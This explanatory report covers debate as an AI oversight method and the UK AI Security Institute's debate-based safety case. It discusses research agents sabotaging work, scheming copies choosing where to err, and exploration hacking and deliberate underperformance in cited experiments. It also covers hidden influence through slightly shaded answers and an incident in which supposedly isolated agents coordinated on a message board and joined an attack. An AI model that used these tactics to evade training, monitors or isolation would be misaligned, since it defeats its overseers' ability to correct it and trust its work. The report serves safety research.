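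Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of saving is possible for every problem that debate can efficiently settle. They say the judge needs to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however difficult the problem, but by their own formula this is close to the best case. If the original judge's calculation took as many steps as the cube of the input length, the judge would need to read about 63 bits. That is still very little, and they also show that a judge who chooses at random what to read can't do much better.

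However, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows exact rules. A person can't assess a sentence in a contract by reading three bits of it, and may need a lot of background to understand even one disputed step. The paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited, or when the judge has to consult human values. It gives good reason to think that the amount of reading isn't the main obstacle to debate, but it doesn't address how hard the reading will be.

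### Can debaters learn to play this way?

All these theorems describe how well a strategy would do once a debater had it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ignores half the problem. Earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. In the November paper's model of training, they have to work this out from a series of verdicts, and nobody tells them the correct answers.

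How often debate gives wrong answers depends partly on the debaters' goal. Suppose each debater tries to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case. The critic's worst case is a proposer that is always right and whose arguments nobody can refute. The critic loses every debate against this proposer, so by this measure a lazy strategy is as good as any other. In one small example, debaters with this goal give wrong answers at least a quarter of the time on average, however long they continue. If the critic's score counts only the debates it could have won, the expected total number of mistakes in that example is at most 1.5.

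Changing the goal doesn't always help. In another example, competing debaters with optimal strategies can still get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

A wrong verdict can also cause many further mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a system learns from one example at a time, its error rate can eventually fall close to the share of examples with wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues show that this can fail in debate. On some problems, each wrong verdict can cause a number of further mistakes proportional to the number that cooperating debaters would make with a perfect judge.

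These examples are artificial, and language models start training with extensive knowledge of how people judge, so the examples show what can go wrong but not what usually happens. Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring cooperative training, but cooperation works in their model because both debaters want the right answer. A developer can't assume this, so relying on cooperation would give up much of debate's appeal as a safety method.

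No theorem yet shows that ordinary training leads to an honest equilibrium. Lechner and colleagues mention two earlier papers on repeated debates in which average play approaches an equilibrium. But in both, the debaters start with a procedure for finding good strategies among an enormous number of possible arguments. Ordinary training would have to find those strategies itself.

For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The training signal may still be weak. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, their theory suggests it could take about 1,000 debates to get a useful signal.

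They also propose using Alice's average reward to test whether training has worked, since at equilibrium a high reward implies correct answers. This test is safe only if Bob plays well, because Alice could earn just as much by lying if Bob is weak or deliberately avoids learning to win (a form of exploration hacking). Poor play did occur in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, which used different rules, when the critic learned to attack correct solutions. When the corrected prover-estimator paper appeared in July 2026, its central empirical question was still how to turn the protocol into a practical training experiment.

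## How does the UK institute's debate-based safety case work?

The safety case is an argument that a company could let a slightly superhuman AI do research for it without risking a catastrophe. Debate training should make the AI's answers correct nearly all the time, and its working conditions should prevent the remaining errors from adding up to serious harm. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving published the argument in May 2025 as a sketch, meaning they wrote down its structure before much of the evidence existed.

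### From nuclear plants to oil platforms

Britain developed safety cases for industries in which a single accident can kill many people. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires nuclear plants to hold a licence. An adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions. The chemical industry came under similar duties in 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. Offshore oil companies had to write safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people and destroyed a North Sea platform.

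Older safety rules often told companies which precautions to take. Under a safety case system, the company that creates a danger has to work out what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. It then has to convince a regulator that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a system is presumed unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise. The argument has to show that the system is safe, so following every rule in a handbook isn't enough.

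It is hard to measure how much this helps. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found evidence of a substantial fall in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. But only nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited the public inquiry into Piper Alpha. HSE was also judging rules it enforced itself, although it hired outside researchers to run the survey.

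Wilkinson thought most of the benefit came from preparing a safety case. While writing one, the operator of a 1970s platform noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. He also thought the system needs a competent, independent regulator that can stop an operation if its safety case is poor.

### Why AISI started early

In 2024 AISI explained why it wanted to write safety cases for AI systems that nobody had built yet. Companies could still argue that existing models could not cause certain severe harms. That argument would fail for more capable models, and nobody knew how to write a full safety case to replace it.

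AISI planned to write sketches, each following one safety method in detail and guessing whatever was still unknown. Other researchers can find flaws in a detailed guess more easily than in a general promise, and they can see from the missing evidence what to work on next. Experts disagreed widely about how likely AI models were to resist safety measures and which measures would work. AISI saw this disagreement as a reason to start early, so that people could criticise and improve the published arguments.

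*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, distinguishes a sketch, a best guess at the argument for a particular system, from a template, a rough argument for developers to fill in. AISI's *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) addresses the claim that an AI system can't give meaningful help to cyberattackers. A later sketch covered AI control. The debate sketch was the first detailed one for a system that could do great harm but, according to the argument, won't. It was also the first to rely mainly on theory about training, with test results as supporting evidence.

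In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau, one of the safety case's authors, said that tests alone can't cover every situation in advance, while a mathematical proof that a particular model always behaves well seems out of reach. As a middle course, the team wanted to prove that any model that had fully learned a certain game would be honest, then collect evidence that the real model had fully learned it. Google DeepMind's plan calls this kind of reasoning an incentives argument.

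Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They argue that most AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. They also want a more systematic search for hazards, and warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case is merely a formality for approving a decision.

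The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it covers both the system's training and its use. It handles hazards less well, naming three ways the agent could do serious harm but working through only one.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Buhl and her co-authors used a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which the safety consultancy Adelard developed. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the example "Unit testing is complete". Evidence can include test results, proofs and surveys of experts. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim. The result is a tree with one broad claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

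Most of the arguments in the debate sketch split a claim into parts. Unless the parts logically imply the whole, the writer must add a side-claim that nothing is missing. For example, when Buhl and colleagues list the ways the agent could do harm, they add a side-claim that the list is complete. Other arguments replace a claim with one that is easier to support, and the writer must then justify the replacement in a side-claim.

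A safety case in this style also records defeaters, which are possible facts that would spoil the argument if true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three types. Suppose a developer says that its human judges are reliable because they did well in trial debates about mathematics. A rebutting defeater would be direct evidence that the judges are unreliable. An undermining defeater would be a flaw in the trials, such as the judges having seen the answers. An undercutting defeater would be that success in mathematics shows nothing about research questions, even if the trial results are sound. The debate sketch includes this last defeater.

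Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, describe the traditional safety argument as positive, building from evidence and assumptions up to the main claim. Writing down the defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, makes it harder for an author to present only the case in favour. The debate sketch has dozens of labelled boxes, including two evidence boxes left empty because there was nothing to put in them.

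### A researcher in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is a language model that an AI company uses only internally, to help with its own research. It is somewhat but not vastly better than people at this work. The company asks it factual and conceptual questions about AI development, but none that involve value judgements. One example is finding the best rule for storing context in software that lets a model operate a computer. Buhl and colleagues expect a typical task to take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting time spent running experiments.

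The company uses two copies of the model:

- **The agent** works in an offline datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent then has a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it can use the computers there however it likes. In that time it does one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.
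- **The adviser**, which the sketch calls an oracle, talks with developers about which questions to study and how to design the research. It can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations.

The argument in the sketch is mainly about the agent. The adviser needs a separate argument, because it could manipulate or blackmail the staff, or give them bad advice. The developer would also have to show that the copies can't secretly work together. Buhl and colleagues note that both arguments are necessary but don't provide them.

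The agent could do serious harm by sending out false research, hiding malicious code in its output, or escaping from the datacentre. The sketch works through only the first. To sabotage research, the agent might fake data, design a misleading experiment or put bugs in the code that accompanies a paper. This would be especially serious if the company relied on the research to make its next, more powerful AI safe, which is one of the main intended uses.

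The arrangement is hypothetical. Even in October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### The strategy in four steps

First, the developer chooses a low-stakes context, where a few bad actions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues think the sealed datacentre plausibly qualifies. The agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the building, and regular resets limit how long it can pursue a plan. People are also probably less biased about technical questions than about moral or emotional ones.

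The developer then uses debate to train a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Any debate game would do if neither debater could earn more reward by being dishonest when both play their best strategies. This must also hold for debaters with realistic computing power, because otherwise training could never reach those strategies. The intended game was prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished.

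The third step is to obtain an exploration guarantee, which would be evidence that no untried strategy would have earned the debaters much more reward. Suppose Bob notices a flaw in Alice's experiment but deliberately keeps quiet, as he does in every debate. He gives up reward, but training can only reinforce what a model tries, so he never learns to speak up. If mentioning the flaw would have won Bob the debate, the guarantee fails and the developer knows that something is wrong.

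Nobody knew how to get such a guarantee, but the sketch lists several ideas. The developer could train another model to predict how much the debaters would gain by exploring further. It could ask a model it already trusts for many answers, keep the best one, and expect the trained debaters to do at least as well. It could also stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward barely fell, that would be some evidence that she had not been holding back. Other ideas involve studying the model's internal structure, and the authors strongly expected that new methods of this kind would be needed.

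This approach spares the developer from having to define or detect scheming, because the developer only has to ask whether the model could have earned more reward in a clearly defined game. But the answer is reassuring only if the reward is trustworthy, since thorough exploration helps the model find better ways to exploit a bad reward.

In the last step, called online training, the developer continues to train the models after deploying them. The developer uses debate to assess every answer the adviser gives and every action the agent takes, and retrains the models at regular intervals.

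The agent's final paper goes through a stricter check. The developer trains a version of the model as a checker, with its own exploration guarantee, and uses it to debate questions such as whether the paper contains false claims. The developer uses the paper only if it passes all of a fixed number of debates. As a hypothetical example, if a false paper had a 10% chance of surviving one debate, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving five, assuming the debates fail independently. But if the judges share a weakness that lets a flaw through, the paper could survive all five almost as easily as one.

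### The four key claims

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts as an error just as a lie does. The developer therefore doesn't have to work out what the AI intended. The argument that the agent won't cause an unacceptable outcome has four key claims.

| Key claim | What the developer has to show | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well | Realistic models can play it well, training has settled down, and it has settled close to the best play | A proof, rewards that have levelled off, exploration guarantees |
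| Good play leads to correct answers | Debate gives the same answers as a much larger process, M, and the answers from M are mostly true | A proof, theory about the structure of arguments, trial debates, tests of the AI judge |
| The AI's behaviour stays similar in use | Retraining stops the error rate from drifting above a set limit | Checks that retraining is frequent and reaches every copy |
| The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Sabotage takes a certain number of bad actions, and the agent can't take that many in one run | Threat modelling, a probability calculation, outside checks that the company follows the rules |

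Together, the first three claims mean that the agent makes errors in at most a small fraction of cases. The fourth claim is that this is enough. The sketch treats each claim as either true or false, but recommends that a real safety case give probabilities.

### Has training found the best play?

To support the first claim, a developer would start with a proof that real models can reach good strategies. In prover-estimator debate, this means Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. The developer can tell fairly easily whether training has settled, because further training then stops raising the rewards.

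Training can lead to the wrong kind of equilibrium. Two debaters may reach a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help either of them, without getting near a global one, where no change would help much. Similarly, a chess player may have perfected one opening, so that no small change improves it, even though a completely different opening would win more games. The sketch depends on a global equilibrium in the models' overall policies, which determine how they play in every debate.

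Buhl and colleagues support this with three further claims. The first is that ordinary training could find the global equilibrium in a reasonable time. They offer only weak evidence for this. Fast algorithms exist for some games small enough to write out in a table, but debate is not such a game. Explaining something that a model knows only as a rule of thumb could also take a very large tree of arguments.

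Next, they claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong. This is one of two claims for which they give no evidence, and they call it mostly a hunch. Training might also get stuck by accident, or a model that understood its own training might manipulate it, which researchers call gradient hacking. They set gradient hacking aside by assuming that the system isn't extremely superhuman. The last claim is that exploration guarantees have ruled out exploration hacking. They describe the lack of a method for obtaining these guarantees as a major gap.

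### A computation too large to run

People can't check the agent's answers against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues support the second key claim by comparing debate with an imaginary process they call M. M breaks a claim into subclaims in every possible way, does the same to each subclaim, and continues to a maximum depth. A simulated human judge gives a verdict at the end of every branch.

Nobody could run M, because the judge would have to consider too many claims. If each claim split into three subclaims, for example, the judge would have 59,049 claims to consider after ten levels and about 3.5 billion after twenty. These figures allow only one way of splitting each claim, whereas M tries them all. A debate follows one path, so it needs only ten or twenty choices by the debaters and one verdict from the judge. If the debaters are good enough to foresee how each path would end, the debate's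 result should match M's.

The argument then has two parts. For the first, the developer needs a proof that debate reproduces M's answers, or something very close to them. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to this proof, because M would find the hidden flaw in such an argument and the debaters might not. The safety case relied on prover-estimator debate to solve this problem.

The developer also has to show that M's answers are true. M is only a hypothesis about how to find the truth, and Buhl and colleagues see three ways it could fail.

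One concern is the structure of the argument. A model may be unable to break some truths down into steps, such as the hunches Barnes described. This would make the AI less useful, but a convincing argument for a false conclusion would be worse. A debater could, for instance, change the meaning of a word between branches, the trick that led OpenAI's researchers to add cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, and the researchers hoped a later protocol would combine the two.

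The second weak point is the judging. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but biases the judges share won't. A developer could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics and look for familiar biases in other subjects, though unfamiliar ones might remain. Most of the judges would also be AI models that imitate people, so the developer has to show that the imitation is accurate and that these models aren't deliberately misreporting what a person would say. Buhl and colleagues suggested testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception. They expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

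The third is stability. Training will never reach a perfect equilibrium, so debate will reproduce a slightly altered version of M, and these small alterations must not change the final answer. This is the other empty evidence box. The authors consider instability less dangerous than it sounds because they expect prover-estimator debate to return no answer when an argument is unstable. If that happened often, the AI would be safe but of little use.

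### Why a few errors might be acceptable

The third key claim depends on online training, which means continuing to train the agent on the work it does during deployment. The agent will meet questions there unlike those in its earlier training, and it may also have been waiting for a chance to behave differently. Online training should correct both problems, provided that nothing irreversible happens first.

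Paul Christiano described this idea in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), and Buhl and colleagues took their low-stakes condition from him. The condition uses the following symbols, the last three of which come from the sketch. This ρ is different from the ρ that measures stability.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ (rho) | The most value that any single decision can lose |
| k | The delay before retraining, measured in decisions |
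| T | The total number of decisions |
| ε′ (epsilon prime) | The highest error rate at the end of debate training |
| ε (epsilon) | The highest error rate during use, which is slightly larger than ε′ |
| Z | The smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome |

A setting is low-stakes if ρk, the damage the AI can do before retraining catches up with it, is small compared with everything at stake. If the reward were perfect, online training should then keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, to within a constant multiple of

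ρk√T

This is called a regret bound. Because the square root of T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If T grows 100-fold, the bound on the total loss grows only 10-fold.

Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for ordinary training methods when the problem has a simple bowl shape, so that every step downhill leads towards the single lowest point. Training a neural network doesn't have this shape. Christiano expected something similar to hold anyway, partly because whatever stops training from finding the best possible model would also limit the aligned model used for comparison. The argument is informal, and he said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

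A reward based on debate isn't perfect, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term for the errors it misses:

ρk√T + ρε′T

To compare the two terms using invented numbers, suppose one decision can lose at most 1 unit of value, retraining takes effect after 10 decisions, and the error rate is 0.1%. Without the constant multiple, the terms are as follows.

| Decisions | Loss while the AI adapts, ρk√T | Loss from errors that debate misses, ρε′T |
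|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million |

The first term matters most at the beginning, but over a long enough period the second overtakes it. More retraining can't reduce the second term, because it comes from errors that the judges reward. The only remedies are a better debate game, better judges or a setting in which each error does less harm.

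Decisions that are each low-stakes can also add up to serious harm. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. An AI could still do enormous damage in that world if people couldn't understand where the steps were leading.

### How many errors does sabotage take?

For the fourth key claim, Buhl and colleagues try to show that the agent couldn't do too much damage even if every remaining error were the most harmful one available. They make this assumption because the agent may be scheming, and may make its errors precisely where the judges won't notice. Their approach resembles AI control, which also assumes a hostile model, and they accept that their argument could count as control, alignment or a mixture.

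The developer would first use threat modelling to estimate Z, the number of bad actions the agent would need to take to commit sabotage. Sabotage should take several, because the agent has to produce a false paper that survives the checker's debates without taking any action that looks suspicious on its own. The developer would then calculate how likely the agent is to take Z bad actions in one run.

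The sketch gives no figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, its error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. The agent would then take two bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 20,000. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of this happening at least once is between 4% and 5%.

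But a scheming agent's errors wouldn't be independent. In 1,000 runs the agent takes 2 million actions, so an average error rate of 0.1% allows 2,000 bad ones. If it can choose where to err, it can make no errors in 800 runs and take ten bad actions in each of the other 200, sabotaging a fifth of the research with the same average error rate.

Resetting the datacentre doesn't necessarily prevent this. The copies don't have to remember one another or communicate if they all follow the same rule, such as making errors only when the question concerns methods for detecting deception. Buhl and colleagues say their argument works only if each run is isolated from the others, and they list two defeaters. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without contact because they are the same underlying system. To rule out the example above, a developer would need a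 limit on the errors in each run, or at least for each kind of question, and not just on the average over everything the agent does.

Sabotage could also be too gradual to count in this way. Pfau worries that a model could steer its users away from a promising line of research for months while giving only reasonable answers, none of which would lose a debate. AISI was exploring a training game that would make the model choose almost at random among equally good answers, so that it couldn't use those choices to pursue a hidden aim. Because the agent continues to learn during use, it might also discover more harmful actions, which would lower Z after the developer had estimated it.

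One of the authors agreed with a sceptical reader of the online version that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch. The company might stop following its own rules, perhaps because the AI had persuaded staff to relax them, or the agent might tamper with its retraining. The authors had spent less time on this claim because they saw the low-stakes setting as a stopgap.

### From a sketch to more dangerous settings

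Buhl and colleagues concluded that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques". In the online version, they added that they weren't confident anyone could fill the gaps in the argument. They thought a developer might still build a decent case by combining it with others, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings, even if each had flaws.

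They also expected that the most dangerous superhuman systems would not be used in low-stakes settings. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim would be false by definition, and the third would fail because retraining after a catastrophe would not help. The low-stakes argument could still be useful if companies used early, carefully confined systems to find ways of making later ones safe.

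The paper suggests two ways to extend the safety case. One is to hold the debates before the AI acts. The AI would propose many possible actions, and the developer would debate and correct these proposals much as online training corrects finished actions. According to the paper, this might rescue the third claim but would only partly rescue the fourth, because even a low error rate allows an occasional disastrous choice.

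The other idea is to get more use out of the evidence for the first two claims. A method for finding situations in which a model would behave badly could help to prove that the model had explored properly. It could also generate training examples that closely resemble real use, so that the model would meet fewer unfamiliar situations later. The paper adds that if a theorem did guarantee a low error rate, it would be reasonable to give significant weight to the possibility that the model is not dangerously misaligned at all. People may also be less likely to overlook severe errors than trivial ones, so the remaining errors would be mostly harmless. The paper calls this plausible but offers no evidence, and a scheming model would look for the severe errors that people do overlook.

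## How well supported are the safety case's assumptions?

Researchers had barely tested the assumptions behind AISI's safety case when it came out in May 2025. They have since tested several, but none has enough support for a company to rely on it. The table ranks the four most important assumptions from most to least supported.

| Rank | Assumption | Best evidence for it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
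| 1 | Developers can tell whether a model held back during training | Simple checks detected models that researchers had trained to hold back | Nobody can guarantee it, and debate may make the behaviour harder to correct |
| 2 | Human judgement is good enough | Debates corrected some people's mistakes on questions with known answers | Nobody knows how often people are wrong about open research questions |
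| 3 | Honest answers are enough for safety | A theorem limits one kind of hidden influence | A debater can win with true statements and still choose them for its own ends |
| 4 | Separate runs of the AI can't work together | The design itself, an offline datacentre with regular resets | Supposedly isolated agents communicated in a real test |

The second and third rows could be swapped without much argument. Either way, the safety case needs all four assumptions, so progress on the first doesn't help much while the last is in doubt.

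### Can developers tell when a model is holding back?

Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them, was only a hypothesis in May 2025. Buhl and colleagues wanted researchers to build models that did it, so that people could practise detecting and correcting it. Jang, Falck and colleagues built such models for *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

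Researchers took an open model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained versions of it to do badly on chosen tasks. They then rewarded those versions for doing well, to see whether ordinary reinforcement learning would restore the ability. On one set of programming problems, the original model passed about 65% of the tests. An altered version did as well as the original on most problems but passed only about 20% of the tests when a problem contained a cue associated with safety testing. Versions that had been thoroughly trained to do badly hardly improved under further training, while those with less of this preparation rose to two or three times their starting score.

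The defences also worked. A second AI that saw only the finished answers could reliably tell these models from less capable ones. Adding a little random noise to a model's internal numbers normally makes it perform worse, but here it briefly improved the suppressed ability, which revealed the suppression. Training on examples of good answers quickly undid the behaviour, in one case raising accuracy from 80% to 98% in ten training steps.

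These results are encouraging for crude cases. The altered models wrote out their reasons for underperforming, and Jang and colleagues expect models that underperform more subtly to be harder to catch. The fastest fix also needs examples of good answers, which a developer may not have for questions that people can't answer.

The same team tested unaltered leading models. When told only that they were in training, the models rarely held back to avoid being changed. When the researchers also supplied a motive and a strategy, some did, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points. In a more realistic test, 12 models found information about their training in files. Another AI classified 23.3% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files were most informative and 17.9% when they were least informative.

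Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. The 17.9% figure casts a little doubt on that conclusion, although even the least informative files gave the models some information about their training. The tests also measured single responses, whereas a model would have to hold back consistently to change the result of a real training run.

### Does debate make the problem worse?

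In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported a study of exploration hacking in debate. In their first experiment, they trained a critic with 8 billion parameters to accept false health claims that it had the knowledge to reject. The share of such claims it caught fell from 56% to 8%. They then tried to restore its honesty with reinforcement learning, using judges that penalised from 10% to 100% of the lapses.

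Even with the perfect judge, the critic improved slowly. Its detection rate rose from about 58% to 74% over the last three checks and was still rising when the experiment ended, whereas an unaltered model had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap between the altered and unaltered models was wider with weaker judges, which matters particularly for debate because it relies on weak judges.

In the second experiment, two copies of a larger model debated multiple-choice questions, with instructions to perform badly on health questions and normally on everything else. Health made up about 14% of the training questions. Accuracy on the other subjects recovered almost completely, while accuracy on health lagged, especially in longer debates.

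Improvement on other subjects no longer carried over to health, an effect Brown and Kirch's team named generalisation splitting. The debaters had not successfully resisted training, since they followed the instruction clumsily and the judges often penalised them for it. When the researchers made health half of the training questions, answers on health and on the other subjects recovered at the same rate. When they removed the instruction, training on the other subjects alone improved health answers almost as much.

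The finding is a problem for exploration guarantees, because AISI's sketch partly relies on rewards levelling off as a sign that training has finished. If questions about detecting deception make up 1% of the training data, a model could fail all of them and lower its average success rate by only one percentage point. The rewards might appear to have levelled off when the model had barely improved on the most important subject. A developer would therefore have to know which subjects to check and look for missed rewards in each.

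Brown and colleagues used small models and didn't test realistic countermeasures. Better debate rules might also help against exploration hacking. Jang's models were less able to resist training on tasks with partial credit than on multiple-choice questions. Kenton and colleagues already gave partial credit in Google DeepMind's debate experiment by combining eight verdicts, though they weren't testing for exploration hacking.

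Training can also fail to produce honest play even when no model is holding back. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to play a version of prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. They updated Bob more often than Alice, as the theory recommends, but training still settled into play that was uninformative or that exploited Bob's weaknesses.

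Guan and Hou argue that the cause was a mismatch between the game's incentives and ordinary training, and not just the model's size. Their experiment can't separate the two, because they trained no larger model and the one they used sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training. They also trained Bob to make accurate estimates, whereas the theorem concerns a Bob who tries to minimise Alice's reward. Their result is a fair warning that the protocol won't work without adjustment, but it is little evidence of how a capable model would play.

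Expert opinion is also unsettled. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood Research says it is highly uncertain about how hard it is to stop models from deliberately underperforming. It expects training to fix the problem easily in some subjects and sees little hope in others, but thinks careful countermeasures would lower the risk substantially. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still lists the problem as a research priority.

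### What if people make the same mistakes?

Mistakes that judges share threaten debate most. If most people misread a certain kind of graph, a debater can win every time by using one. AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025) proposes a way to limit the damage. It assumes that people are wrong about a small share of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones.

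Suppose a debate could put any of 10,000 equally likely questions to human judges, who are wrong about at most 1% of them. Under the proposed rule, Bob may choose any 100 questions and replace the judges' answers with his own. If Alice's whole case depends on one judgement, such as whether an experiment was fair, Bob can overrule it and she loses. If she needs a majority of 300 separate judgements, and the judges agree with her on all 300, Bob can reverse only 100 of them, so she still wins by 200 to 100.

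With ideal debaters, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would still hold whichever 1% of the answers were wrong. This requirement is similar to stability, but applies to human mistakes. Sometimes she won't have such an argument either for or against a claim. The developer should then treat the question as unsettled, even if all the available judgements happen to be correct.

Bob's full list of questions would in practice be far too long to write down, so the proposal uses a copy of Bob saved at the start, as in cross-examination. Whenever a question comes up, the developer asks the copy whether that question is on the list. The judge also tries the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Bob has to work out in advance which human answers he might need to overrule, and AISI had no solution to this problem.

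A more basic difficulty is deciding what the 1% is a percentage of. If it covers every question people might ask about AI research, there could be a million questions and Bob could overrule 10,000, enough to reverse all 300 judgements behind Alice's argument. A reader made this point in the online discussion with a mathematical example in which Bob could overrule every answer relevant to the debate, so Alice would struggle to prove anything.

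The developer could instead count only the questions that trained debaters ask. Bob would then have far fewer answers to overrule. But debaters choose their questions to win, so they may focus on the ones that people get wrong. Someone who is right about 99% of everyday questions could be wrong about most of these.

The same reader asked how anyone could set the percentage without knowing the correct answers. One reply suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that have more time. This seems a sensible start, although experts can share a mistake too. The other suggestion was to raise the allowance for errors until the system stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. That would show how large an allowance a developer could make while keeping the system useful, but not how often people are wrong, which a safety case needs to establish.

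Participants in Carro's study corrected some of their false beliefs, but the questions had known answers and nobody had trained the debaters to win. The safety case depends on people judging open questions after training has rewarded the debaters for whatever arguments persuaded them.

### True answers can still mislead

The sketch counts any correct answer as honest, but a correct answer can leave a false impression. An agent writing a paper that compares two ways of detecting deception might report three experiments in which the method it preferred did well, and mention that method's one serious failure in a footnote. Every sentence would be true, so a debate about whether the paper contained false claims might reveal no problem.

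*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a paper from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, examines this gap mathematically. In one example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and secretly wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. It can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also suggests poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict, but the debater has influenced the judge's opinion on a question it wasn't asked to address.

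Their theorem concerns doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice estimates a probability at each step of a calculation. Since even honest estimates are slightly off, the judge has to tolerate small errors. Alice can use that tolerance to convey a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting her estimates very slightly up or down. When the conclusion depends only weakly on each step (a K of 1), she can shift every estimate by almost 1/2,400 and still win about as often.

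One such estimate reveals almost nothing, but the total revealed over a debate grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shading. By that formula, Alice would need a few million steps to convey one fact clearly, so this is a slow way to influence anyone. She probably has more ways to do this in ordinary language, where she also chooses the examples, their order and the emphasis. Holland's team cites other research from 2026 in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

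The proposed remedy lets Bob object to a pattern as well as to a single estimate, by asking the judge to check whether Alice's recent estimates all lean the same way. Checking 256 steps together is enough to catch shading of 1/2,400, and checking more steps catches smaller amounts. Under the new rule, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shades her estimates by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time.

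This gives the judge more work and prevents only a consistent bias in one direction. Holland and colleagues also measure how much information gets through, not whether it misleads anybody. They show that a correct verdict doesn't rule out hidden influence, but they don't show that such influence would cause a disaster.

AISI anticipated part of this problem. Buhl and colleagues noted that debates about a finished paper might miss true but misleading claims, and hoped that debating each of the agent's actions as it works would catch some of them. For choices that look innocent separately but do harm together, they mentioned unexploitable search, their term for making a model choose almost at random among equally good answers.

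Suppose the agent could present each paper's results in four equally good ways. Over 50 papers, it would have 50 chances to push its readers in whichever direction suits its own aims. Making it choose at random would remove those chances, because random choices favour no direction and carry no message. This would deal with the problem more completely than Holland's remedy, which only limits how far the agent can slant its presentation.

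But somebody has to establish that the four versions are equally good. An agent could also fail to propose a better fifth version, and choosing at random among the four wouldn't reveal this. Unexploitable search, which appears only in a footnote in the 2025 sketch, would therefore still depend on the developer's ability to detect exploration hacking.

### Isolated agents that weren't isolated

AISI's fourth claim assumes that runs of the agent cannot coordinate. Later events have challenged that assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of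 them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

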